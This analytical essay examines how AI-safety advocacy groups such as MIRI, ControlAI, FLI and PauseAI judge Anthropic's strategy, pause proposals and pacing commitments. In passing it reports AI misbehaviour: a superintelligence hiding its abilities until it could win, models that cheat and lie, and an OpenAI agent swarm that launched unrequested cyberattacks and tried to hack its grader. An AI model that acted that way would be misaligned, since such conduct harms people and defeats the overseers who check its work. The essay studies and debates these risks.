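- Nobody would get a second chance. A hostile superintelligence would hide its abilities until it could win, so good behaviour in earlier tests would prove little.
- Researchers will not solve these problems before someone builds the system, even with AI to help them.

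If all five are true, a careful company has very little advantage over a careless one. It may test its models more thoroughly and sincerely want to build something that benefits everyone, but it still does not know how to give a superintelligence the goals it intends.

MIRI thinks that even if a careful company were more willing to stop, this would help little unless others stopped too. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A joint American and Chinese pause without global enforcement might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. MIRI therefore focuses on persuading governments and makes little effort to reward the more cautious companies.

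This argument is about what would happen and does not settle how much each developer deserves blame. Nor does it imply that safety research is worthless. MIRI still supports some alignment work, and according to a supporter of PauseAI's British branch, the book calls interpretability researchers heroes but expresses doubt that they can succeed in time without political action.

Rejecting any exception for a careful developer requires much more confidence that superintelligence would cause extinction than supporting a halt does. If a careless developer had a 95 percent chance of causing extinction and a careful one 94 percent, it would hardly matter which of them built superintelligence. If the chances were 30 and 10 percent, it would matter a great deal, even though most people would consider both risks intolerable. Scher and colleagues argue that a 10 percent chance of extinction is enough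 to justify a halt. Someone with Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent could agree with them and still hope that Anthropic stays ahead of its competitors until governments act.

### The premises that Anthropic's defenders reject

The May 2026 newsletter *AI Radar #27* compares MIRI's outlook with that of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and concludes that "the crux is factual more than ideological". MIRI and Clark both expect AI to transform the world. Anthropic's defenders disagree with MIRI about particular premises, and they do not all reject the same ones.

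Dario Amodei seems to doubt the first. Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, says Amodei is sceptical that intelligence far above the human level would bring large additional benefits, though Shlegeris thinks Amodei is wrong. If Amodei is right, a superintelligence might be dangerous but still beatable.

Others doubt that alignment is so hard. In March 2025, Raemon, a critic who writes on LessWrong, summarized Anthropic's outlook as a belief that aligning superintelligence is probably manageable and that researchers learn more from quick experiments than from trying to think far ahead. Hubinger and Carlsmith are more worried. They accept that nobody has an adequate plan but think researchers might still find one, perhaps with help from AI.

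Scher and colleagues identify this automated research as a key focus of Anthropic's alignment science team, and concede that it might work if developers were far more cautious than they are today. They object that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, while systems strong enough to solve it may be too dangerous to build. People would also need to know either that these AI researchers were already aligned or that they could get useful work out of misaligned ones. This is a good reason not to rely on the plan, but it doesn't show that the plan will fail, and the case against any exception requires something closer to that.

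The claim that nobody would get a second chance depends partly on how quickly AI improves. One commenter on *The Problem*, MIRI's online statement of its case, thought the argument relied on AI becoming superintelligent very quickly. The commenter argued that if researchers instead had three years to work with systems close to human level, it would be much harder to say whether AI would take over. A careful developer could do more in three years than in three weeks, so its care would matter more.

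The critic Clara Collier objected in a review of the book that MIRI's argument had barely changed since 2008, when Yudkowsky expected researchers to program AI by hand. Today's most capable systems learn from human writing, so they might also pick up human values. Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee speaking for himself, answered that the type of AI had never been central to the argument. He thinks the change makes things worse, because developers understand a system they train less well than one they design part by part. Another critic replied that "hard to make safe" is a much weaker claim than "everyone will die", and that defending the second requires details about how real systems work.

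Sabien is right that a general argument can survive a change of technology, but such an argument cannot easily support so much confidence, as the critic says. The evidence in Scher and colleagues' paper does not justify that confidence either. Scher and colleagues note that users can still trick models into breaking their rules, and that models cheat on tasks and lie despite their developers' efforts to stop them. These failures show that current methods are unreliable and are a reason to expect trouble with more powerful systems, but they are much weaker evidence that no developer, however careful, could find better methods in time.

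### The draft international agreement

On 18 November 2025, the MIRI Technical Governance Team released an example of the agreement it wants. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and be the first members of its executive council. The coalition would regulate new training runs by the total number of calculations they use:

| Calculations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
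| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | The coalition must approve and monitor the training |
| More than 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

The upper limit is low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that was near the frontier in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, four times what the agreement would allow. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and the coalition could adjust it later.

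A limit on calculations would not be enough, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same amount of computing. The paper cites an estimate that reaching a given level of ability takes a third as many calculations each year. At that rate, after four years a model trained just under the limit would match one that takes about 8 × 10²⁵ calculations today. Progress can also come in jumps, as with the transformer, the design behind modern language models, which was worth nearly two years of ordinary improvement. The agreement would therefore also ban research that makes general AI more capable or undermines the monitoring.

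Inspectors would check all this mainly by monitoring the specialized chips used to train AI. Governments would search for existing chips using sales records, electricity consumption, intelligence and whistleblowers, and would track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored facility. At first, inspectors would need physical access to tell whether chips were running existing models or training new ones. Monitoring research would be harder, but the paper estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. The coalition would respond to violators with diplomacy and sanctions first, and could escalate to other ways of disrupting a project.

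Under these rules, Anthropic could keep selling its current Claude models from monitored data centres. It could also develop specialized systems, train small general models, and presumably continue safety research that did not make AI more capable. It could not train a more powerful successor or look for better training methods, however good its safeguards were.

Even these permissions depend on what existing models can do. Scher and colleagues believed their rules would be sufficient if governments adopted them in late 2025. They warned that once a model could cause a catastrophe or substantially automate AI research, the coalition would have to restrict its use as well as its training. The longer governments wait to adopt the rules, the less certain it is that Anthropic could keep selling its latest models after a halt.

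The restrictions could end after alignment researchers had built a record of success over several years and experts agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence. The paper suggests that a globally monitored project might then continue development, so a careful private company would not automatically be allowed to resume its work. Yudkowsky and Soares would rather have humanity increase its own intelligence first and leave alignment to smarter people. Bourgon has written that it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence.

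The paper acknowledges serious drawbacks. People would lose the benefits of better AI, the United States would give up its lead, and governments could abuse their new surveillance powers. It argues that the present race is worse than the risk of such abuse, because the race might leave perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. That comparison is reasonable if superintelligence is close and would obey its owners. Someone who thinks superintelligence is far off would see new surveillance and little benefit.

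The larger problem is that neither government was willing to sign. The paper predicts that this will change once leaders understand the danger, and proposes building up to the full agreement in stages, starting with measures to increase transparency and confidence between states. If governments will not yet agree to a halt, MIRI's fallback is an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to halt AI development later. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) argues that countries could build this without first agreeing that a halt is necessary, and that it might appeal to people who worry more about terrorism or instability than extinction. Of MIRI's proposals, this one would be the easiest for Anthropic's defenders to support, because someone who thinks a halt today would be a mistake may still want governments to have the option.

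### Bensinger's charges

In spring 2026, Rob Bensinger, who had worked at MIRI for 13 years, accused Anthropic and some of its allies of obscuring the danger. His post on X answered someone who had asked what effective altruists had done badly about AI risk. He began with the money and talent that the movement had given to two leading AI companies in their early years. He then criticized "Dario and a cluster of Open-Phil-ish people" for three habits:

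- They expect vastly superhuman AI soon but worry only about risks they can already observe, because they distrust arguments about future systems.
- They carry on unless someone proves that alignment is intractable, yet they assume that governments cannot cooperate unless someone proves that they can. This lets them make cooperation harder without feeling responsible.
- They play down their fears in order to look respectable and gain influence that they can use later.

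Bensinger later explained that he had deliberately phrased these views to expose their flaws, so nobody at Anthropic would accept these descriptions. His most important argument is in the second, where he wrote that builders in other kinds of engineering have to show that their product is safe, and cannot proceed just because nobody has proved that it will kill people. He also thought governments were quite willing to ban frightening technologies, including many far less dangerous than superintelligence.

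### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander, a widely read blogger on AI and effective altruism, thought most of this was untrue. He pointed out that Karnofsky had publicly put the chance of disaster at 50 percent and said that if everyone thought as he did, "we would probably just pause AI development". Amodei had given a 25 percent chance that things would go "really, really badly" and wished for five to ten more years before human-level AI. Amodei thought rival countries made an enforceable slowdown very hard, but that American companies could slow down if the United States stopped selling chips to China.

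Alexander mainly objected to how MIRI treated everyone else. He thought each plan would probably fail, so he wanted people to try a "portfolio" of them, including campaigning for a pause, working inside AI companies and advising governments. He thought most of the field was doing this well, but that MIRI and a few people at PauseAI attacked every other approach to force people into theirs. He supported their campaign in theory, but felt like "a chump trying to cooperate while you're defecting".

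He also thought that if MIRI had got its way, Anthropic would not exist, nobody concerned about safety would work at the other companies, and xAI, Meta and OpenAI would be racing with much weaker safety teams. AI might have arrived a couple of years later, but he thought the delay would have been useless because people become alarmed only as the danger approaches. He called Bensinger's point about bans "too glib", since no government had successfully banned anything so valuable and so far advanced.

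Alexander's alternative history leaves out the political work that people worried about AI might have done during the delay. Oliver Habryka replied that the more than 200 of them who joined Anthropic or tried to influence OpenAI from within could have drafted treaties and explained the danger to politicians, which would have made the two extra years much more valuable. But Habryka's alternative is just as hypothetical, and it assumes that many people who wanted to do technical research would have been good at diplomacy.

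Another commenter objected to the portfolio itself because its strategies may interfere with one another. If researchers fix the obvious faults in a dangerous model, its developer may release it sooner, while less obvious faults remain. Someone else doubted that this happens often, since companies already release models with known problems. If a company would release the model anyway, fixing its faults is a clear gain. The objection is strongest where an obvious fault would have persuaded a company or government to wait.

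### Shlegeris on both of them

Shlegeris thought both posts were badly wrong about who believed what. Bensinger had grouped Amodei with people such as Karnofsky and Carlsmith, who had spent years at Open Philanthropy thinking about dangers nobody could yet observe. Shlegeris thought the first habit was a fair but simple description of Amodei's view, and that it was somewhat reasonable to accuse Anthropic of the second. But he said neither described Open Philanthropy's AI researchers, who had never pressed him to hide his concerns. He also said Anthropic did not see itself as coordinating with the safety movement at all.

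He also rejected Alexander's accusation of sabotage. He said MIRI spends nearly all its effort warning about misalignment and arguing for pauses, which he generally supports, and very little attacking other safety advocates. He thinks its staff sincerely believe the other plans are bad, but he also thinks MIRI overstates its case and therefore gives poor advice.

Alexander accepted this and withdrew his claim that MIRI had a strategy of undermining effective altruists. He had taken serious-sounding posts by several of MIRI's communications staff as an official position, and Yudkowsky had told him they were not. He kept a narrower complaint against Bensinger, some people at PauseAI and perhaps Yudkowsky. He still saw Amodei as a possible ally whom critics should avoid alienating.

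Shlegeris also said he believes Amodei sincerely puts the risk of catastrophic misalignment below 5 percent, which complicates Alexander's defence of Amodei. If so, most of the 25 percent must refer to other disasters, and Alexander suggested that Amodei worries a great deal about permanent dictatorship. A listener who took 25 percent as the chance that AI would kill everyone would have misunderstood Amodei. This makes him look more honest than Bensinger's third charge implies, but it also supports Bensinger's complaint that the public learns very little from phrases like "really, really badly".

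### Bensinger's answer

Bensinger apologized to Shlegeris for sounding harsher than he intended and called his phrase about Amodei and Open Philanthropy sloppy. He explained that the discussion had begun with his estimate that effective altruism was about 55 percent likely to have had a positive overall effect on AI risk, and that he had been listing what he saw as its worst mistakes. These included Open Philanthropy's support for OpenAI and the movement's role as "a talent pipeline for Anthropic".

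One participant guessed that about 55 percent of effective altruism's safety talent, weighted by ability, worked at the company, but another doubted it. The guess depends on who counts as talented and who counts as an effective altruist, so it only weakly supports an exact figure. It does more to show why outsiders find it hard to separate the movement from the company.

Bensinger replied to Alexander that Anthropic should be judged by what someone would learn from its typical message, giving most weight to the messages it promotes most, and not by whether a few frightening quotations could be found. The front page of its website carried no urgent warning, and Amodei had given his 25 percent figure only when an interviewer asked. Bensinger argued that a company building something it thinks might kill everyone should be raising the loudest possible alarm, but that Anthropic mostly sounded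 like an ordinary business that took safety seriously.

He thought Amodei's January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* had the same fault. He quoted the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote that the essay strongly implied Anthropic could handle the technical problem if it kept a small lead. Greenblatt did not believe this and expected that many of Anthropic's safety staff did not either. That September, Hubinger admitted that there was no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, which supports Greenblatt's view.

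On China, Bensinger accused Amodei of arguing for a race earlier and more loudly than any other AI chief executive, and of dismissing an agreement before anyone had seriously tried to negotiate one. Amodei's essay had warned that MIRI's pessimism about alignment could be self-fulfilling. Bensinger replied that pessimism about cooperation was a clearer example, since governments are less likely to negotiate if the leading companies tell them it is pointless. He accepted that a ban would be hard to achieve and said he had only wanted to correct people who dismissed it. Amodei might still be right about China's leaders, but his doubts would need evidence about China, and a company that profits from continuing to develop AI is a poor judge of that evidence.

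Bensinger asked how his criticism could sabotage anyone, and doubted that an Anthropic researcher would give up interpretability work because MIRI disapproved of the company. He thought it unfair to call MIRI's criticism of Amodei a betrayal while treating Amodei's criticism of MIRI as cooperation. He repeated accusations that Anthropic had misled people about the RSP and its plans not to accelerate progress, and recalled that MIRI's early doubts about OpenAI had met similar appeals for unity. Alexander's partial retraction suggests that this part of Bensinger's answer was largely right.

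Bensinger's complaint about candour does not depend on MIRI's view of alignment, so someone who wants Anthropic to keep building frontier models can accept it and reject the rest of MIRI's case. He said he had never asked Anthropic to call the situation hopeless, and that the company could believe it had a good chance of success while describing the danger much more plainly.

A participant who briefs European officials thought the argument about tone was secondary. He estimated that about 2 percent of the policymakers he met knew enough about extinction risk to have an opinion, and about 88 percent had never discussed it. Only one had mentioned Yudkowsky and Soares's book to him. These are one person's impressions, but they suggest that few officials had heard either MIRI's warning or Anthropic's milder one.

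Anthropic's messages became more alarming within months, when Hubinger and Amodei publicly agreed with much of Coxon's warning. But they were responding to a resignation that had already drawn enormous attention, so their statements are weak evidence that Anthropic would have warned so strongly unprompted.

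## ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute on Anthropic's June 2026 proposal to slow down

ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) both want governments to prohibit superintelligence, so under present conditions neither would let even a careful developer build it. But when Anthropic wrote on 4 June 2026 that it expected to slow down or pause if its rivals verifiably did the same, FLI said the news should give everyone hope, while ControlAI warned people not to count it as a win.

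### What Anthropic wrote

Marina Favaro and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote the post *When AI builds itself* for the Anthropic Institute, a research group inside the company. The post is about recursive self-improvement, which they said had not happened yet and was not inevitable, but could come "sooner than most institutions are prepared for".

Much of Favaro and Clark's evidence came from inside Anthropic. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Favaro and Clark thought this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity, because the measure counts lines and ignores quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent guessed they produced about four times as much with Anthropic's best model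 as they would have without AI. The company suspected the true figure was somewhat lower.

Writing code faster is only part of the job, since a system that builds its own successor must also decide what to try. Three tests came closer to measuring this:

- **Speeding up training.** Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold.
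- **Running a research project.** Claude agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The floor was the weak model's own performance, and the ceiling was the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computing.
- **Choosing the next step.** Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone off course. It showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026.

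Some limitations weaken the last two results. Humans chose the research problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models. The third test used only moments when the researcher had chosen badly. When Anthropic repeated it on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better than the researcher only about 20 percent of the time. Favaro and Clark disclosed all of this. They concluded that AI development was probably heading for a period in which AI does most of the work and people still set the direction. The evidence fits that conclusion better than a claim that Claude was about to take over its own development.

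Anthropic thought the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, so that alignment research and society could keep up. If developers could check that others around the world had really stopped, Anthropic expected that it "would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that the other companies at or near the frontier verifiably did so too.

The proposed pause would require several well-funded developers in more than one country to stop on the same terms, each with proof that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides. Favaro and Clark noted that a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and that whoever secretly continued might take the lead. Countries took decades to build systems for verifying arms treaties. Anthropic could pause alone immediately, but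 Favaro and Clark thought this would achieve much less because it would mainly change which company was in front.

Anthropic promised that the institute would do research with others to help build the systems that a credible pause requires. The company also promised to organize conversations in the coming months with policymakers, researchers, civil society and other AI companies, and to publish the results.

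### The Future of Life Institute's welcome

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) replied on 8 June. Its *Statement* (2026) recalled that AI companies had ignored its 2023 letter asking for a pause, and described Anthropic's post as an echo of that letter. Anthony Aguirre, FLI's president, warned of "a runaway to superintelligence". He said AI companies were recognizing, in public and in private, that a pause or slowdown "in certain developmental pathways" was crucial. "This should give everyone hope," he added, "and we stand ready to work with anyone who agrees."

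Aguirre used Anthropic's admission to support what FLI had been saying for three years, without praising the company's conduct or withdrawing FLI's call for a prohibition. This is a sensible tactic for a campaign group, because a politician who ignores activists may listen when a company worth almost a trillion dollars says that its own product could get out of control.

The tactic risks giving a company credit for something it has not agreed to do. FLI wrote that Anthropic had "urged companies to consider slowing down or pausing development". This slightly overstates the original proposal, in which Anthropic wanted the world to have that option and made its own participation depend on its rivals. Some journalists went much further. Fortune (2026) reported that the company was "urging an industrywide pause in AI development". Scientific American wrote, more carefully, that Anthropic thought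 frontier companies should be ready to slow down.

### ControlAI's critique

ControlAI published *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* on or about 10 June in response to coverage like Fortune's. ControlAI wants a coalition of countries that would prevent the development of superintelligence at home and abroad, and it works mainly by persuading legislators. Headlines matter to it because a legislator who thinks AI companies already want to stop may see less need to make them stop.

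ControlAI first pointed out that wanting the option to pause is different from asking for a pause. It then argued that Anthropic's vagueness was deliberate. It said Anthropic mentions many possible risks and benefits without committing itself to any of them, so it can later claim to have foreseen whatever happens. According to ControlAI, this also lets the company show concern to worried employees, journalists and politicians while promising rapid progress to investors and technology enthusiasts.

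ControlAI's main example was Clark's CNN interview after the post came out. When Anderson Cooper asked whether Anthropic wanted the whole industry to slow or pause, Clark began by saying that the company had built powerful technology and was "going to keep building it." ControlAI also recalled that two years earlier Dario Amodei had described a pause as the "most extreme" version of an extreme position.

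ControlAI therefore advised readers to judge Anthropic by its actions and unambiguous statements, in which it saw no sign of restraint. Anthropic was devoting much talent and money to recursive self-improvement, hiring well-known scientists to automate AI research and, according to ControlAI, telling investors that this would give it a decisive advantage. ControlAI predicted that Amodei might now argue less openly against people who wanted a pause, but that the company's actions would change little.

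Much of the critique was about OpenAI. On 9 June, Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published an essay proposing an international organization that could coordinate action, "including slowing frontier development when needed". The essay also restated their goal of building an automated AI researcher. ControlAI saw the same technique in the essay and Anthropic's proposal, and thought it had a common origin because Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI and Clark had built up OpenAI's media relations and lobbying. It gave examples of OpenAI changing its message. Altman asked Congress for regulation in 2023, but by 2025 the company was warning that regulation would weaken America against China. OpenAI also spent 2025 trying to override state AI laws, then endorsed state legislation in Illinois in spring 2026.

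The comparison with OpenAI makes it harder to treat Anthropic as an exception, but it is weak evidence about Anthropic's motives because OpenAI's reversals show how OpenAI behaves. Anthropic's founders may have learned OpenAI's methods while working there or, as their supporters believe, found a reason to leave. ControlAI also compared both companies with the makers of leaded petrol and cigarettes, who hid harm they knew about. That comparison fits Anthropic badly, because Anthropic had just published evidence of the danger it was accused of obscuring.

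### The replies on LessWrong

When ControlAI's staff posted the critique on LessWrong, one reader checked the CNN interview and found that the quotations were incomplete. After saying that Anthropic would keep building, Clark had compared the situation to driving a car with a gas pedal and no brake pedal. He said the world might one day want to take its foot off the gas and spend time using the advances it already had. ControlAI had also accused him of avoiding a question about losing control of AI. He began his answer with the problem of trusting these systems, but ended by asking how people could "maintain control over fleets of scientists" far larger and faster than any before.

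Clark's full answers are much more consistent with the June post than ControlAI's extracts are. But they also support ControlAI's basic point, because Clark described a brake that somebody might want in future and did not ask anyone to use it now.

The same reader objected to the claim that Anthropic had made "no concrete commitments", since it had promised to hold conversations about self-improvement and publish the results. The reader conceded that this was much weaker than a commitment to pause. Outsiders can check whether Anthropic keeps the promise, which makes it more than a general expression of concern. But Anthropic could keep it without slowing down at all, so it does little to answer ControlAI's complaint that the company's words did not restrain its conduct.

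Another commenter thought ControlAI had quoted too little of a long post that explained in detail why competition made firm promises difficult. The commenter also saw a contradiction in saying that the companies were moving at full speed but still needed to reassure people who wanted speed. The second objection is less persuasive, because even the fastest company has to keep raising money and deal with politicians who dislike regulation.

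Amodei published a policy essay on 10 June, a few hours after ControlAI's critique. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he called for mandatory tests of whether a model could escape control or automate AI research. Alex Amadori of ControlAI replied on X that this would not deal with catastrophic risks because "development, not deployment" had to be restricted worldwide. The distinction is important for recursive self-improvement because a company can use a model to build the next one before releasing it, so a law that only controlled releases would come too late.

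### What Anthropic did after June

Anthropic followed up on the research promise in September. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies report how much of their AI research is done by AI, how they divide their computing power, and how well people oversee their AI agents. It also gave Anthropic's own current figures. Regular reports would help outsiders notice a change of pace, although a company could report false numbers.

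That same month, Amodei went well beyond the June post, writing, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for and tried to hack the system grading them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

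His plan had three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. The second would need government support, partly for legal reasons, and the third would need China to take part.

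The evaluators are most relevant to the June conditions, since nobody can trust a pause without a way to check it. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), METR's 5 November assessment found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. The thresholds Anthropic had adopted by July call for stricter precautions if the speed of AI progress doubles and automation is a plausible cause. If METR was measuring the same thing, Anthropic was close to that threshold.

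The assessment also exposed a problem with verification. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. This concern is legitimate, and it will arise in any pause among competitors, because the best proof of what a company is doing may also teach its rivals how to do it. Those rivals would have to trust METR's judgment without seeing the basis for it.

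On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the start of its next model's training from November to January. Anthropic used some of the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, and Amodei said he would extend the delay if progress was unsatisfactory. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei's argument that six weeks is "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

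None of the June conditions had been met, so Anthropic was doing more than it had offered. Its shares had begun trading less than two weeks earlier, a time when a company has good reason to avoid alarming investors. The share price rose about 8 percent in early trading that day, so investors do not seem to have minded.

Anthropic was much more hesitant to limit recursive self-improvement. It will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model for research that makes future models more capable. Amodei had recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, and he said Anthropic might lengthen its own wait over time.

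Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called the offer so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. In September he had compared Amodei's plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 km/h to 50. He now thought 85 was more accurate, and in either case he wanted the car to stop. He assumed, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude would separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the most dangerous systems. The 14-day wait Amodei adopted would then add up to 84 days, and the 60 to 90 days he recommended would add up to between 360 and 540. Both totals are upper limits on the time gained, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during each wait. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, and only the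 longer waits might provide about that much time.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supported several of Amodei's ideas for legislation but did not accept his defence of racing in order to set an example. He argued that if the industry's best practices are still "woefully inadequate", encouraging rivals to copy them does not make up for encouraging them to race as well. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) also reported that some critics thought the proposed legislation would allow dangerous progress to continue. By then Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar were promoting a bill to ban superintelligence, which is much closer to what ControlAI wants.

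In December, OpenAI and Anthropic, which ControlAI had accused of using the same technique, were discussing a shared limit. Pachocki had published figures showing how OpenAI's pretraining loss had fallen over time. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and lower is better. He suggested that each company adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which included Anthropic's own loss curve. He welcomed the idea but identified three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss.

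Because the limit is defined by loss, which does not depend on the second stage of training, where reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve problems and write code, a company could respect the limit and still make its models considerably more capable. Even so, the exchange addressed some of the questions from June. Reaching the limit on loss would trigger a halt, and reaching a milestone in monitoring would end it. In Pachocki's version, each company would apply the limits to itself, which leaves open who decides whether it has complied.

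The September measurements and Kaplan's paper are a reasonable start on the research Anthropic promised. They do less to fulfil its other promise, because both are the company's own work and neither reports the results of conversations with policymakers and civil society.

### Whether a conditional offer is support for a pause

Anthropic's June offer resembled a country's offer to disarm if its rivals do so under inspection. Such an offer can be valuable because, if every frontier developer made it and the inspections worked, they could all stop even though none of them was willing to go first. A LessWrong reader added that people who expect catastrophe and people who expect AI to go well can both want the option of a pause, and that insisting on a pause now would drive the second group away. MIRI's proposal for an "off switch" relies on similar reasoning.

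But a company can influence whether its own conditions are ever met. Admitting evaluators and publishing its loss curve make a verified pause somewhat more likely, while telling governments that a pause is a bad idea makes it less likely. Amodei was still telling them this in November, when he called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable".

"Infeasible" is consistent with the June post, but "undesirable" is harder to reconcile with it. Amodei's reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes companies can build it safely. Perfect verification would address only the first of these. He may have meant a long or unilateral halt, but he did not say so. The June offer is therefore good evidence that Anthropic supports having the means to pause, but much weaker evidence that it would agree to use them.

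ControlAI described the post accurately, and its readers would have been less surprised by Amodei's November essay than readers of the early headlines. Its forecast was less accurate. It expected little to change, but Anthropic delayed a model, admitted evaluators and restricted its use of new models for research, if only for 14 days. ControlAI also thought Amodei might become quieter about his opposition to a pause, but he stated it openly in the essay where he announced the delay, which does not look like an attempt to please everyone.

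FLI's hope that companies would accept the need for a slowdown was partly justified. But Amodei attributed his change of mind to faster progress and the OpenAI incident, so there is little reason to credit FLI's friendlier approach. Altman and Elon Musk had both responded favourably to Amodei's September essay, but Dave Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) questioned whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, especially when led by the company that was winning.

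FLI soon stopped relying on cooperation. On 24 September it welcomed world leaders' calls for pacing but asked for practical solutions. Four days later its director of policy, Mark Brakel, responded to a joint statement by heads of state under the headline "We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement". That demand is milder than the ban some protesters want, and Anthropic's 14-day wait technically meets part of it. But FLI was now treating the companies as targets of pressure, much as ControlAI had in June.

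## PauseAI, Stop AI and the protests at Anthropic's offices

PauseAI and Stop AI both want Anthropic and every other frontier developer to stop training more powerful models, and both protest outside the companies' offices. They disagree about whether the halt should ever end and whether protesters should break the law to achieve it. Other people organized several of the best-known protests at Anthropic, so the demands made there don't reliably show what either group wants.

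### How the two groups differ

PauseAI wants a binding international treaty to eventually back its proposed pause, which would last until people know how to keep superintelligence safe. It describes the pause as a means to an end and says it would support a better way of preventing catastrophe if one appeared. It asked Transformer to stop calling it anti-AI because many PauseAI members work in AI or were excited about it before they came to fear it.

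Stop AI wants a permanent ban, and San Francisco Download (2026) gives its mission as ending the AI industry entirely, which goes well beyond banning superintelligence. If that is accurate, Stop AI would object to today's Claude and its successors, whereas PauseAI wants to pause the training of the most powerful systems.

The groups also use protests for different purposes. PauseAI wants to show politicians that many voters care about the danger, so it stays within the law and tries to look mainstream. It borrows a theory from the activist Bill Moyer, who thought a successful movement needs ordinary citizens, reformers inside institutions, rebels who force an issue onto the agenda, and organizers who win over the majority. PauseAI sees itself as the organizer. It accepts that radicals can widen the range of ideas politicians will consider, but fears losing credibility if the public mistakes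 it for a radical group.

Stop AI's members engage in civil disobedience. They block company entrances and accept arrest, and they sometimes end up in court. In autumn 2025, someone from the San Francisco public defender's office went on stage at an event to hand Sam Altman a subpoena for the trial of Stop AI members who had protested outside OpenAI.

PauseAI is a federation of more than fifteen national groups that run their own campaigns but must accept a common charter and code of conduct. The central team can withdraw a group's right to use the name. Maxime Fournes, who helped build the French branch, now leads the organization, and its founder, Joep Meindertsma, sits on the board. PauseAI US is a separate organization with its own leaders, so Holly Elmore's statements are not PauseAI's official position. Stop AI is a Bay Area group that grew out of a "No AGI" hashtag. AGI, or artificial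 general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks.

### The November 2025 incident at OpenAI

Stop AI's founders split from PauseAI in 2024 because it would not let them take illegal action. PauseAI US had a new reason to stress that the two groups were separate in November 2025, when OpenAI reportedly locked down its offices after threats from someone linked to Stop AI.

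Stop AI said a senior member had allegedly renounced nonviolence and assaulted another member who had stopped him from trying to buy weapons. The group denounced his actions and, fearing he would attack OpenAI's staff, warned the authorities and AI companies. PauseAI US said it "does not work with StopAI and has not since StopAI was founded", and repeated its commitment to nonviolence and obeying the law.

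Transformer points out that PauseAI organized a protest in 2024 with the man Stop AI named. This helps explain why outsiders confuse the groups, though it does not contradict the statement if the protest took place before Stop AI existed. PauseAI considers any association with violence one of the worst things that could happen to its movement, and says it would have to cut ties quickly and publicly. Stop AI reported its own member, which is evidence that the group still rejected violence.

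### Whether to treat Anthropic differently

PauseAI thinks some developers race because they expect a worse outcome if they drop out, while others are reckless. It agrees with the former that one developer pausing alone is not a long-term solution. It wants a treaty that would bind all developers, so it has little reason to single out Anthropic for criticism or to exempt it. In 2026 it cited Anthropic's statement about wanting the option of a pause as a sign that doubts about the race were spreading.

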